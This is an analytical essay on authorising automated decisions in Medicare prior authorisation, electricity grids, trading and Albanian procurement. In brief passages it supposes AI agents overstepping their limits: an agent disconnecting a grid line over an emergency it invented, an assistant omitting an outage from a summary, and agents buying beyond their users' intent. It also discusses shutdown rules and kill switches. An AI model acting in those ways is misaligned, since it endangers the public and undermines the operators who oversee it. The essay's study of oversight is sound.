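Doctors do not have to ask for approval, but if they treat a patient without asking, the contractor suspends the claim and the company reviews it before Medicare pays. The doctor then has 45 days to send the records. From July 2026, companies could exempt doctors from both kinds of review if they had made at least ten requests and had at least 90 per cent of them approved.

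### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their refusals avert. For a refused request, the payment is

0.25 × *B* × (1 − *d*) × *q*

where *B* is Medicare's average spending on that service in the area. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that companies don't earn money for savings that predate them. The multiplier *q* depends on the company's quality score and ranges from 0.90 to 1.

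Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 5 per cent. A company earns nothing for approving the treatment. For a refusal that stands, it earns $237.50 if it has the highest quality score and $213.75 if it has the lowest.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other features discourage unjustified refusals. The company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. It can receive only one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.

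Whether this is enough depends on how many patients and doctors persist. If each reversal costs a company $40 in extra work and doctors get half of its wrongful refusals reversed, the company still gains about $99 per wrongful refusal on average. Wrongful refusals stop being profitable only if doctors get about 86 per cent of them reversed. The costs are invented, and the calculation leaves out CMS's power to audit companies, withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot. But it suggests that patients depend much more on those audits than on the quality multiplier.

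### Who has the authority to refuse?

Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began. GAO answered yes in a legal decision issued in May, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). It found that CMS's notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims from the regional contractors to the technology companies. A contractor still issues the denial, but it must follow the company's decision.

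HHS had replied that the notice was only guidance, that the pilot was voluntary and that it did not change what Medicare covers. GAO disagreed that the notice was only guidance and pointed out that only the companies had volunteered. Doctors in the six states must face a review and can choose only when it happens. GAO also reasoned that changing who decides can change the result even if the criteria stay the same, especially when the new decision-makers use different technology and have a different financial interest.

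The regional contractors are private insurers too, so the pilot did not take these decisions away from civil servants. However, Medicare pays the contractors' costs of reviewing claims, whatever they decide. WISeR also differs from the communications fund that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. A private company's forecasts for that fund had no effect until a public agency approved them, whereas a private company's refusal in WISeR takes effect through a contractor that cannot reject it.

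GAO had to judge the pilot by its potential effects. It said the actual effects on coverage were unclear, and it did not find that any company had wrongly refused care.

### Refusals, delays and lost treatments

Much of what is public about the companies' performance comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS to obtain. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

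Results in Texas were less severe. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports that EFF's complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which companies approved 62 per cent of requests there at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage nationally. The comparison with Medicare Advantage probably makes WISeR look stricter than it is, because CMS chose services that it already suspected were overused. The rise from 62 to 84 per cent is more informative. It means that 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first later succeeded, so reviewers were evidently willing to change the initial result. Either the first round stopped many requests that deserved approval, or doctors had sent incomplete records.

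Refusal rates also leave out patients whose doctors never request approval. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* that compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, patients in the six states received epidural steroid injections 15 per cent less often than the researchers expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other services they studied was nearly 20 per cent lower. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

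Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said that it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. WISeR was working as intended if most of that care was wasteful, but the fall would be a failure if doctors had stopped offering useful injections because the paperwork took too long. Medicare's accounts would show a saving in either case.

### Start-up failures and evidence about AI

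Many of the early problems had little to do with AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | What CMS complained about | Written reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
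| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said they had not affected clinical review |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working a month after its original deadline | None |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and refusal patterns that "raise questions" | None |

CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS did so because the company had missed its 72-hour deadlines, and the findings did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

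Innovaccer's software for Ohio was not ready. About a month before the launch, the company told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until the system was fully working, according to EFF's records. CMS had declined to delay the start, and Innovaccer said it had no other option. Any requests approved this way are not evidence of how well AI or clinicians judge medical need, because neither assessed it.

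These failures still hurt people. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for answers. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. But a broken portal needs a different remedy from a bad model. More staff and a working portal would clear a backlog without making refusals more accurate.

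CMS's letter questioning Virtix's pattern of refusals is the strongest sign of a problem with the decisions themselves, but the pattern has several possible explanations. The software might misread records, the clinicians might refuse too readily, doctors might send poor documentation, or many of the treatments might be unnecessary. EFF points out that little is known about the companies' AI systems.

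To detect rubber-stamping, CMS could check how long the clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software. It could also give a random sample of cases to outside clinicians who don't know the original decision. If they approved 30 of 100 refused requests, CMS could estimate that roughly 30% of the companies' refusals were for care that Medicare covers. CMS says it regularly audits decisions against its coverage criteria, so it may already have some of this evidence.

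In early December 2026 the pilot was still running. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to overturn it. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot going expires on 11 December, which gives its opponents another opportunity. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities.

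### Why only refusals need a clinician

Like WISeR, several state laws on private health insurance treat refusals and approvals differently. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide what is medically necessary. A Texas law of 2025 bars automated systems from making an adverse decision, wholly or partly. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and exercise independent judgement. All three laws allow insurers to automate approvals. They do not govern traditional Medicare, which is a federal programme, so patients in WISeR depend on CMS's requirement for clinician review.

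Refusals need human review more than approvals do because a wrongful refusal harms a sick person who may be unable to contest it, whereas a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money. Automatic approvals also save time. If a clinician needs ten minutes per case and software can approve 800 of 1,000 requests, reviewing the other 200 takes about 33 hours, instead of 167 hours for all 1,000.

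The rule suits insurance better than organ allocation, where approving an organ for one patient means refusing it to others. Medicare pays for every injection that meets its criteria, so approving Bill Curry's does not deprive another patient of one.

Automatic approvals still need some checking. Spinal injections and implanted devices carry risks, so approving an unnecessary one can harm the patient as well as waste money. Clinicians may also become worse at reviewing if they see only requests that the software would refuse, because they may come to expect a reason for refusal. That would add to any automation bias. Mixing in some requests that the software would approve, without saying which, would give clinicians a reason to look at each file afresh.

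A clinician's review also does not cancel the financial incentive to refuse. At $150 an hour, ten minutes of a clinician's time costs $25, about a tenth of what the company earned from a refusal in the earlier example. Paying companies the same for every properly completed review, whatever the result, would remove the reward for refusing, but it would also remove the feature that CMS hoped would make them look hard for waste.

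These laws work only if regulators define a refusal broadly enough to include requests that a company leaves unanswered for 83 days, or dismisses over a missing billing number without judging their medical merits. California's inclusion of delays is therefore valuable. But no law on refusals can help patients whose doctors have stopped submitting requests, which may account for some of the missing injections in the *JAMA* study. To find those patients, CMS would have to follow people with back pain in the six states, whether or not anyone submitted a request for them.

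## Electricity grids, where some decisions are too fast to approve

The clinicians who review Medicare requests in WISeR have up to three days for each. A grid that loses a large power station may have only seconds to cut demand before more equipment fails, which is too little time for a person to approve the cut. Other electricity decisions take hours or years.

| Decision | Time available | What is automatic today | Who holds authority | What AI could propose |
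|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and automatic load shedding | Milliseconds to seconds | Relays disconnect faulty lines or blocks of customers | Planners design the scheme and utilities install it | New settings, or different circuits to cut |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | Software sets each power station's output and sends the instructions | Grid operators, under market rules that regulators approve | Cheaper plans, or faster calculations |
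| Rotating power cuts | Minutes to hours | Software switches circuits once an operator confirms | Grid operators set the amount, and utilities usually choose the circuits | A rotation that does less harm |
| Investment | Years | Some of the modelling | Utility boards and regulators | Which lines or power stations to build |

### Two seconds to respond

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting customers so that the rest of the grid survives. To see why some of it has to be automatic, consider what happens when a power station fails. North American grids run at 60 Hz, and the heavy spinning parts of their generators store energy. Customers go on using as much electricity as before, so the missing power comes out of that stored energy. The generators slow down and the frequency falls, at first by

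rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1 per cent fall in frequency releases about 2 per cent of the energy.

Suppose a 60 Hz grid stores 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy and loses 2 gigawatts (GW) of generation. The frequency falls by 2 × 60 ÷ (2 × 200) = 0.3 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would take about 2.3 seconds to reach 59.3 Hz, the level at which automatic load shedding began in Texas in 2021. With half as much stored energy, it would take about 1.2 seconds. Normally, other power stations and batteries stop the fall well before then by raising their output, but they also do this automatically.

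A grid's frequency rises when a large user suddenly stops drawing power. By May 2026, data centres and similar users had done this often enough that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, issued an alert requiring seven actions. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), the changes happened in seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses". Much of the alert covers work for people to do beforehand, such as modelling, studies and protection settings.

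AI may be too slow for these decisions as well. A language model that took five seconds to answer could not choose whom to disconnect within 2.3 seconds. But it could propose, months earlier, which circuits the relays should cut, leaving people plenty of time to consider the proposal.

### Who authorises an automatic cut

Automatic shedding is a standing authorisation. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires regional planners to design the scheme and utilities to install relays that disconnect customers according to that design. In simulations, the scheme must stabilise any part of the grid that might become isolated, even if generation there falls short by up to 25 per cent of demand.

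The planners must test the design by simulation at least every five years. If part of the grid separates and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the scheme, they must assess within a year how well the scheme worked. If they find deficiencies, they must reassess the design within two years of the event. The authorisation has no expiry date, but these deadlines at least require someone to review it.

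The standard mainly governs how much demand the relays must cut and how the frequency must recover. It largely leaves utilities to choose which neighbourhoods lose power. Before finalising a scheme, planners must reply in writing to comments from utilities and transmission owners, but the standard doesn't require them to reply to residents, and few people know whether a relay could cut off their street.

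According to AEMO's *Manual Load Shedding Standard* (2019), each Australian state has a coordinator, appointed by a minister, who sets out which users are sensitive and the order in which the national operator may manually disconnect and restore supplies. The order may still be unfair, but people can complain about it to someone in government.

### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies across Texas just as people turned up their heating. ERCOT's operators ordered a first cut of 1 GW at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, and by about 2 a.m. they had ordered more than 10 GW of cuts. The frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, just above the level at which relays would have started disconnecting customers, and stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations could have disconnected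 to protect themselves, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

People had time to make these decisions because the power stations failed over an hour rather than all at once. If the operators had been slower, relays would have shed load automatically. This backup allowed the operators to take a few minutes to decide.

ERCOT set the size of the cuts, and the utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. The cuts peaked at 20 GW and lasted almost three days. Utilities had planned to rotate them, but many could not. They kept power on for circuits that served hospitals and other critical services. They also left on the circuits with automatic relays, so that the relays could disconnect them if the frequency fell again. Nearly all the cuts therefore fell on the remaining circuits. Some families had no power for days, while empty offices that shared a circuit with a critical service stayed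 lit. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold.

Exempting some circuits from rotating power cuts can lengthen the cuts on the rest. Suppose a utility serves 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand and must cut 300 MW. If every circuit takes a turn, each is off for 30 per cent of the time, or about seven hours a day. But if 400 MW is on protected circuits and another 250 MW is on circuits with automatic relays, only 350 MW can take turns, and those customers are without power for nearly 21 hours a day. If the utility had installed switches that separated 200 MW of ordinary homes and offices from the hospitals on their circuits, the figure would fall to about 13 hours.

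No rotation could have shared the cuts evenly among this utility's customers that night, because earlier decisions about exemptions and switches had already determined most of the allocation. An AI system could have been most useful a year before the storm, by calculating how many hours of power each neighbourhood would lose and which switches would shorten the longest blackouts.

Texas utilities cut power to some gas wells and processing plants because nobody had registered them as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel. Software working from the same list would have made the same mistake, however well it optimised. NERC's emergency standard (the grid operator PJM posted a copy in June 2026) requires plans to minimise the overlap between circuits chosen for cuts and circuits that serve loads essential to the grid's reliability. That requirement would help keep gas flowing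 to power stations, but it does not help a utility choose which of two neighbourhoods to cut off.

Extreme events can prevent operators from rotating outages elsewhere too. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in much of the central United States and Canada, warns in *When manual load shedding is necessary* that operators may have to cut a lot of demand quickly while protecting hospitals and emergency services.

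### What operators have the authority to do

NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each operator of the high-voltage network to keep its part reliable, by its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. Power stations and local utilities must obey an instruction unless they physically can't or it would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell the operator.

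The same standard requires an assessment of the network's condition at least every 30 minutes. Software that dispatches power stations every five minutes can send six sets of instructions between required assessments. People supervise this process and can intervene, but they do not approve each set of instructions.

None of these requirements mentions AI, but NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. A power station would therefore probably have no duty under this standard to obey an order that an AI agent composed and sent by itself. However, an organisation's "own actions" could include automatic switching of its own equipment. The standard thus protects human authority over commands to other organisations better than it protects human approval of what a utility's software does on the utility's own network.

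It also requires network operators to give their control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. If that equipment included an AI system, a supplier would need the staff's approval to take the system offline for an update during a storm.

Many utilities already make manual cuts with control-room software that shows how much power each circuit is using, prompts the operator to confirm each action and rotates the cuts at set intervals, according to MRO's *Managing periods of bulk power system instability*. Staff practise the procedure in drills and on simulators. An AI system could choose the circuits in such a program while the operator still confirmed the cuts, but an operator with a minute to confirm 40 circuits would have little chance of judging the choice.

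### How grids use AI now

Most AI in grid operations informs decisions that people make. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that could give operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster. In California, the grid operator CAISO has been piloting Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. CAISO's staff must read many outage reports, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the relevant details, links them to maps, equipment data and weather, and summarises them in ordinary language.

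This account of Genie comes from *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026) describes a February 2026 conference session on the tool's "deployment in an operation environment". This is weak evidence that CAISO relies on Genie in daily operations, because OATI sponsored the session and the description still called the tool a product in development.

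An assistant like Genie cannot switch anything off, but it can influence what people approve. Suppose two power lines supply a town and one is already out of service. If the assistant omits the outage from its summary, an operator might approve maintenance on the other line. Requiring human approval would prevent this only if the operator could find the missing outage report in time.

Stewart and colleagues describe a system that acts more directly. Entergy Louisiana uses AI and smart-meter data to predict when transformers will fail, send crews to replace them and reroute power. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. To judge how much AI contributed, we would need to know how many of those outages conventional automatic switches would have prevented.

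The laboratory's assessment found that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. In one design it describes, a neural network proposes an action and a model of the grid's physics checks it. The check can reject a plan that would overload a line, but it can't detect that a plan which is safe for the grid leaves the wrong people without power, unless someone has written that judgement into the check as a limit.

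### Should an AI agent be able to act directly?

The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest when a person could approve the decision within minutes, but customers would be without power in the meantime. Suppose a storm cuts off some homes and an agent could reconnect 1,500 of them through a neighbouring line. Waiting ten minutes for a busy operator to approve the plan would add 15,000 customer-minutes without power. But if the plan is wrong, it would overload the neighbouring line and cut off 5,000 other homes for two hours, adding 600,000 customer-minutes.

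If the operator would catch every such error, direct action saves more customer-minutes than it loses only when fewer than one plan in 40 is wrong. If the operator would miss half of them, the threshold rises to one in 20. A physics check could make bad plans much rarer. But customer-minutes are the wrong measure for deciding whether to reconnect a line that a crew may still be repairing, because a mistake could kill someone. Such a line needs a lock that neither the agent nor a hurried operator can bypass.

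Tom Alrich, who writes about cybersecurity rules for the grid, opposes giving AI agents any direct control of it. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid*, he describes a discussion in which several well-known specialists considered how, not whether, to extend NERC's security standards to allow AI. Some suggested treating agents much like staff who have passed a background check and completed training. Alrich objects that "the grid needs 100% certainty" and that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. He argues that an agent able to disconnect a line in an emergency might one day do so in response to an emergency it made up.

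No operator or relay meets that standard either. In Texas, people cut off some of the gas supply that their power stations needed. Coglianese and Lai's test of comparing a system with what it would replace seems fairer, provided it accounts for how far each error could spread. Alrich's point about auditing still matters, because an agent may have no record in storms as severe as the one it faces.

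Alrich does accept AI that advises authorised staff, and thinks it creates a problem only if they are naive enough to follow it blindly. The experiments with radiologists and doctors suggest that he underestimates the risk, since trained professionals often followed wrong advice when they were free to reject it. Still, advice is safer than letting AI control the grid directly, because staff have to act on a wrong recommendation before it affects the grid.

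NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, before most of the current interest in agents. It treated AI as a support tool whose answers operators must be able to question, and warned against seeing "humans as hazards", according to the American Public Power Association.

### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of this equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also warns that some AI systems may not respond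 quickly enough. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance does not rule out all direct control by AI. Where AI changes the logic that controls equipment, it recommends that a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor trigger human involvement. It also recommends that operators be able to switch off AI features and that logs distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. It warns that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

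Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to "traditional automation or manual" control. Stewart and colleagues similarly suggest that high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection may need fallbacks and manual conditions, while low-consequence ones such as customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. But a person could not take over from a failed protection system in 2.3 seconds, so if a utility let a learned model control its relays, the fallback would have to be traditional automation with fixed settings.

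This is only guidance, so a utility can ignore it. Idaho National Laboratory found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector in 2025 and doubted that rules would keep pace with adoption.

### The shutdown rule that Montana dropped

As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required an annual review and test of a plan for running the facility without the AI system.

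Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the bill in April. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the rules. The change is easy to miss because Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed the signed bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure" in January 2026.

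The text the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The operator has to develop the policy "after deploying the system", and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section does not require the operator to test a fallback or keep the ability to switch the AI off.

The duty also applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act exempts systems for narrow procedural tasks. It also exempts systems that give information or recommendations in natural language, if they have a policy against unlawful content. A utility could therefore argue that the law does not cover a chat-based adviser in its control room, even if operators nearly always follow its advice.

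One reasonable objection to the original rule was that turning off a system during an emergency can itself cause a blackout. The bill required operators to consider such disruption before a full shutdown. The risk is also a reason to test the fallback before an emergency, which the bill required too. Without such a test, control-room staff might be unable to stop the AI safely, even if they had the right to stop it.

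### Decisions that leave time for approval

Once operators have stabilised the frequency, they usually have time to consider who should bear a power shortage. On the first night in Texas, nobody could have discussed each circuit. By the second day, the utilities had been cutting power for more than 24 hours. In a similar shortage, an AI system could propose a new rotation every few hours, and the current one could continue while a supervisor examined the proposal. Any delay would prolong the current rotation but would not endanger the grid.

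For the supervisor's approval to be meaningful, the proposal should show the longest blackout in each neighbourhood, the people known to depend on medical equipment, and how the current rotation would change. A list of 200 circuit numbers would not be enough. The supervisor should also be able to add information, for example that a shelter has opened in a school.

Investment decisions leave far more time for human approval. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study how proposed power stations would affect its network. Stewart and colleagues report that it is working with Hitachi and the chip maker NVIDIA on AI that could shorten these studies by up to 80 per cent. Even then, a study would take roughly four to five months, during which engineers could check the AI's assumptions and objectors could commission their own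 study. Applicants could also choose a conventional study as a baseline for comparison.

The choices that determine who loses power in an emergency can go through the same kind of process. Before each winter, a utility could ask its regulator to approve the rules for exempting circuits and placing automatic relays. It could also publish how many hours each district would probably be without power in a severe shortage. Residents facing 21 hours could then argue for the switches that would reduce that to 13 while there was still time to install them.

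## Financial capital and public investment

Investors need nobody's permission to entrust their savings to a reckless manager or to software that nobody understands. A utility, by contrast, answers to a regulator for how it shares out a power shortage. Whether the owner's consent is enough to authorise a program's decisions depends largely on who bears the losses if those decisions are bad.

### What a mandate authorises

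A client who hires a fund manager usually signs a mandate, which states the aim, lists the permitted investments, sets limits and lets the client end the arrangement. Suppose a pension fund gives a manager $100 million and allows no more than 5 per cent to be invested in any one company. If the manager's software buys $4 million of shares in a shipping company, the fund has authorised the purchase, even if none of its trustees has heard of the company. A $6 million purchase would exceed the limit and be unauthorised, even if the shares did well.

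A mandate, like any standing authorisation, can fail to rule out some risks. The software could put $4 million into each of 20 shipping companies without breaking the 5 per cent limit, leaving 80 per cent of the money dependent on one industry. Fiduciary duty covers part of this gap by requiring managers who owe it to look after the client's interests with care and not put their own interests first. American investment advisers owe this duty under a 1940 law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, said in 2019 that clients cannot waive it entirely. A manager who let the software concentrate the money in shipping would probably breach the duty even though each investment was within the limit.

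A firm that uses software owes the fiduciary duty itself, because software cannot owe one. This is consistent with Engin and colleagues' demand that someone be able to bear responsibility. The duty does not require a person to approve each trade, but the firm must understand the software well enough to judge whether it suits the client, and must monitor what it does.

### When the losses fall on other people

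Suppose an investor puts in $10 million, borrows $90 million and lets a program buy $100 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 15 per cent, the investor loses the $10 million and the lender loses the other $5 million. The investor's consent covered only the investor's own loss. The lender also agreed to take a risk, but if the lender is a bank, its depositors and the officials who run the public scheme that insures them probably never heard of the program.

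Credit differs because the person harmed may have no money invested. A bank's shareholders can authorise software to choose borrowers, but rejected applicants have not consented to its criteria. That is partly why the law forbids lenders to discriminate, and why the Court of Justice of the European Union, in the SCHUFA case, treated a credit score that determines the outcome as a decision about the applicant.

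Decisions about essential services are harder still. If a fund owns a water company, the fund's software might calculate that cutting pipe repairs and paying a larger dividend gives the best return. The fund's investors could consent to that, but the households that drink the water can't switch to another supplier.

Defenders of owner consent can reply that almost every investment decision affects other people. Selling shares slightly lowers their price for other shareholders, and refusing to fund a bakery may disappoint people nearby. If such effects gave the public a right to approve investments, little private investment would remain. Lenders also charge for the risks they take, and officials may judge those risks less accurately than the people whose money is at stake.

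This reply seems right about ordinary investments. When the owners can follow the main risks, can withdraw their money and would bear nearly all the loss, their consent is enough. The reply is much less convincing about depositors and water customers, who could not refuse the risk or be paid for it. Even in these cases, the public usually exercises its authority by setting limits, such as the capital a bank must hold or the service a water company must provide. As with Stone and Mittelstadt's insurers, the public can authorise the limits without approving any particular investment.

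Private investment choices together determine which industries and towns grow, so Kulveit and colleagues' worry that software could steer resources away from people applies to capital as much as to electricity. Having a person approve every trade would do little to prevent this, because each trade could make sense for its owner. Taxes and investment law act more directly on the combined effect of these trades.

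### How a broker stops a bad order

Trading software can act thousands of times before a person finishes reading one order, so financial firms rely on automatic checks. A client's software often reaches an exchange through a broker's connection. In outline, the controls work like this:

1. The broker sets a limit on how much each client, and the broker itself, may have at risk.
2. The client's software sends an order to the broker's system.
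3. The system adds the order to the client's existing exposure and rejects it if the total exceeds the limit.
4. The system also rejects orders with an implausible price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would break trading rules.
5. An order that passes goes to the exchange, and the broker's compliance staff receive a report of any trade.
6. If something goes wrong, a stop function, or kill switch, cancels orders still waiting at the exchange and blocks new ones.

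The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires the limits and checks in the first five steps. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so a client such as a hedge fund cannot loosen them to get an order through. There is a narrow exception for clients that are themselves brokers. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. European rules explicitly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a stop function.

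The broker must block any order that exceeds limits people have set in advance, even if the hedge fund placing it is willing to lose its money. A machine applies the limits, and the trader cannot overrule it. The rule's stated purpose, which the law firm Seward & Kissel quotes, includes protecting other market participants and "the stability of the financial system".

A stop function cannot undo completed trades. A firm that stops its software after buying $1 billion of shares by mistake still owns the shares, and somebody has to decide how to sell them.

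### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, had trading limits in 2012, but they did not block anything. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm updated the software that sent its orders to exchanges but missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server did not register when orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders.

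By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own, and it lost more than $460 million. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to the system that entered orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop them. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million. The positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders after about a second.

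Knight's staff intervened and made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. An automatic limit would have given them time to find the cause before they changed anything.

Knight's owners bore most of the loss, but its orders also harmed others. The orders helped to move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 per cent, and other investors traded at those prices. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule. The SEC also found that Knight had not made the required certification for 2012.

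A limit can work as designed and still be useless if it is set too high. In a later case, the SEC found that Merrill Lynch had caused "mini-flash crashes" on at least 15 occasions because its limits were so high that they had no effect, according to Mondaq's *SEC settles charges with firm for market access rule violations*. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed a single order of 5 million. Whoever authorises limits for an AI system should therefore check how often those limits would have been triggered in the past.

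### AI agents that trade and pay

These checks work as well on an AI agent's orders as on any other program's, because they do not depend on the reason for a trade. They give less protection when many agents act alike. If 50 firms each allow their agents to sell $100 million of bonds, the agents could sell $5 billion in the same few minutes without any firm breaching its limit.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her speech *Agents of change* that AI agents which respond to the same triggers could make a market panic worse. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In laboratory experiments, language models have herded less than human investors do, but researchers could induce them to herd by telling them to maximise profit. The results are therefore only modestly reassuring,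 since many trading firms would give the same instruction.

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are studying the question with language-model agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Breeden suggested that such work could test whether markets need a way to limit or halt all trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. For most of the trading day, American exchanges already pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. No investor's mandate could authorise such a halt, because the halt also binds people who want to keep trading.

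In a speech, Breeden doubted that anyone could rely on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift by the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked in March for more work on agents in payments and markets.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI. Its recommendations on oversight reflect the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. If one AI system monitors another, a bank's board can still be accountable for both. The proposals are not binding, but they "strongly" encourage boards to consider safeguards, as quoted in Reuters' *Global watchdog calls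 for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its December 2025 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. The same problem arises in payments. Someone who tells an agent to keep the fridge full has authorised it to buy groceries, but perhaps not a $400 ham. Breeden said that regulators and industry still had to settle how people should consent to a series of purchases and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

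### Albania's AI minister

Officials spend public money under authority that voters give them through a legislature, since the money has no single owner who could consent to its use. In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government. He said that decisions on public tenders would move to Diella step by step, and that this would free them of corruption.

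The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama legally responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella's title therefore did not break the chain of authorisation, although it could easily have misled the public about who was ultimately responsible.

By late 2026 the government was describing a smaller role for Diella. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology would support every stage of a purchase, but people would still make the decisions. More than a year after Diella's appointment, the new procurement system did not yet exist, though Rama said that Albania was ready to start building it. Diella would use the system to collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers and to help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

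The agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations concern people at the agency and do not show that Diella favoured any bidder, but the people who control the software can still take bribes.

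Rama's own figures also weaken the case for an AI decision-maker. He said that purchases without open competition had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. If so, Albania achieved most of that improvement with ordinary laws and online tendering, before Diella was in a position to award anything. (A competition can still be rigged, so the figures do not show that corruption fell as much.)

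### Who cancelled the humanities grants?

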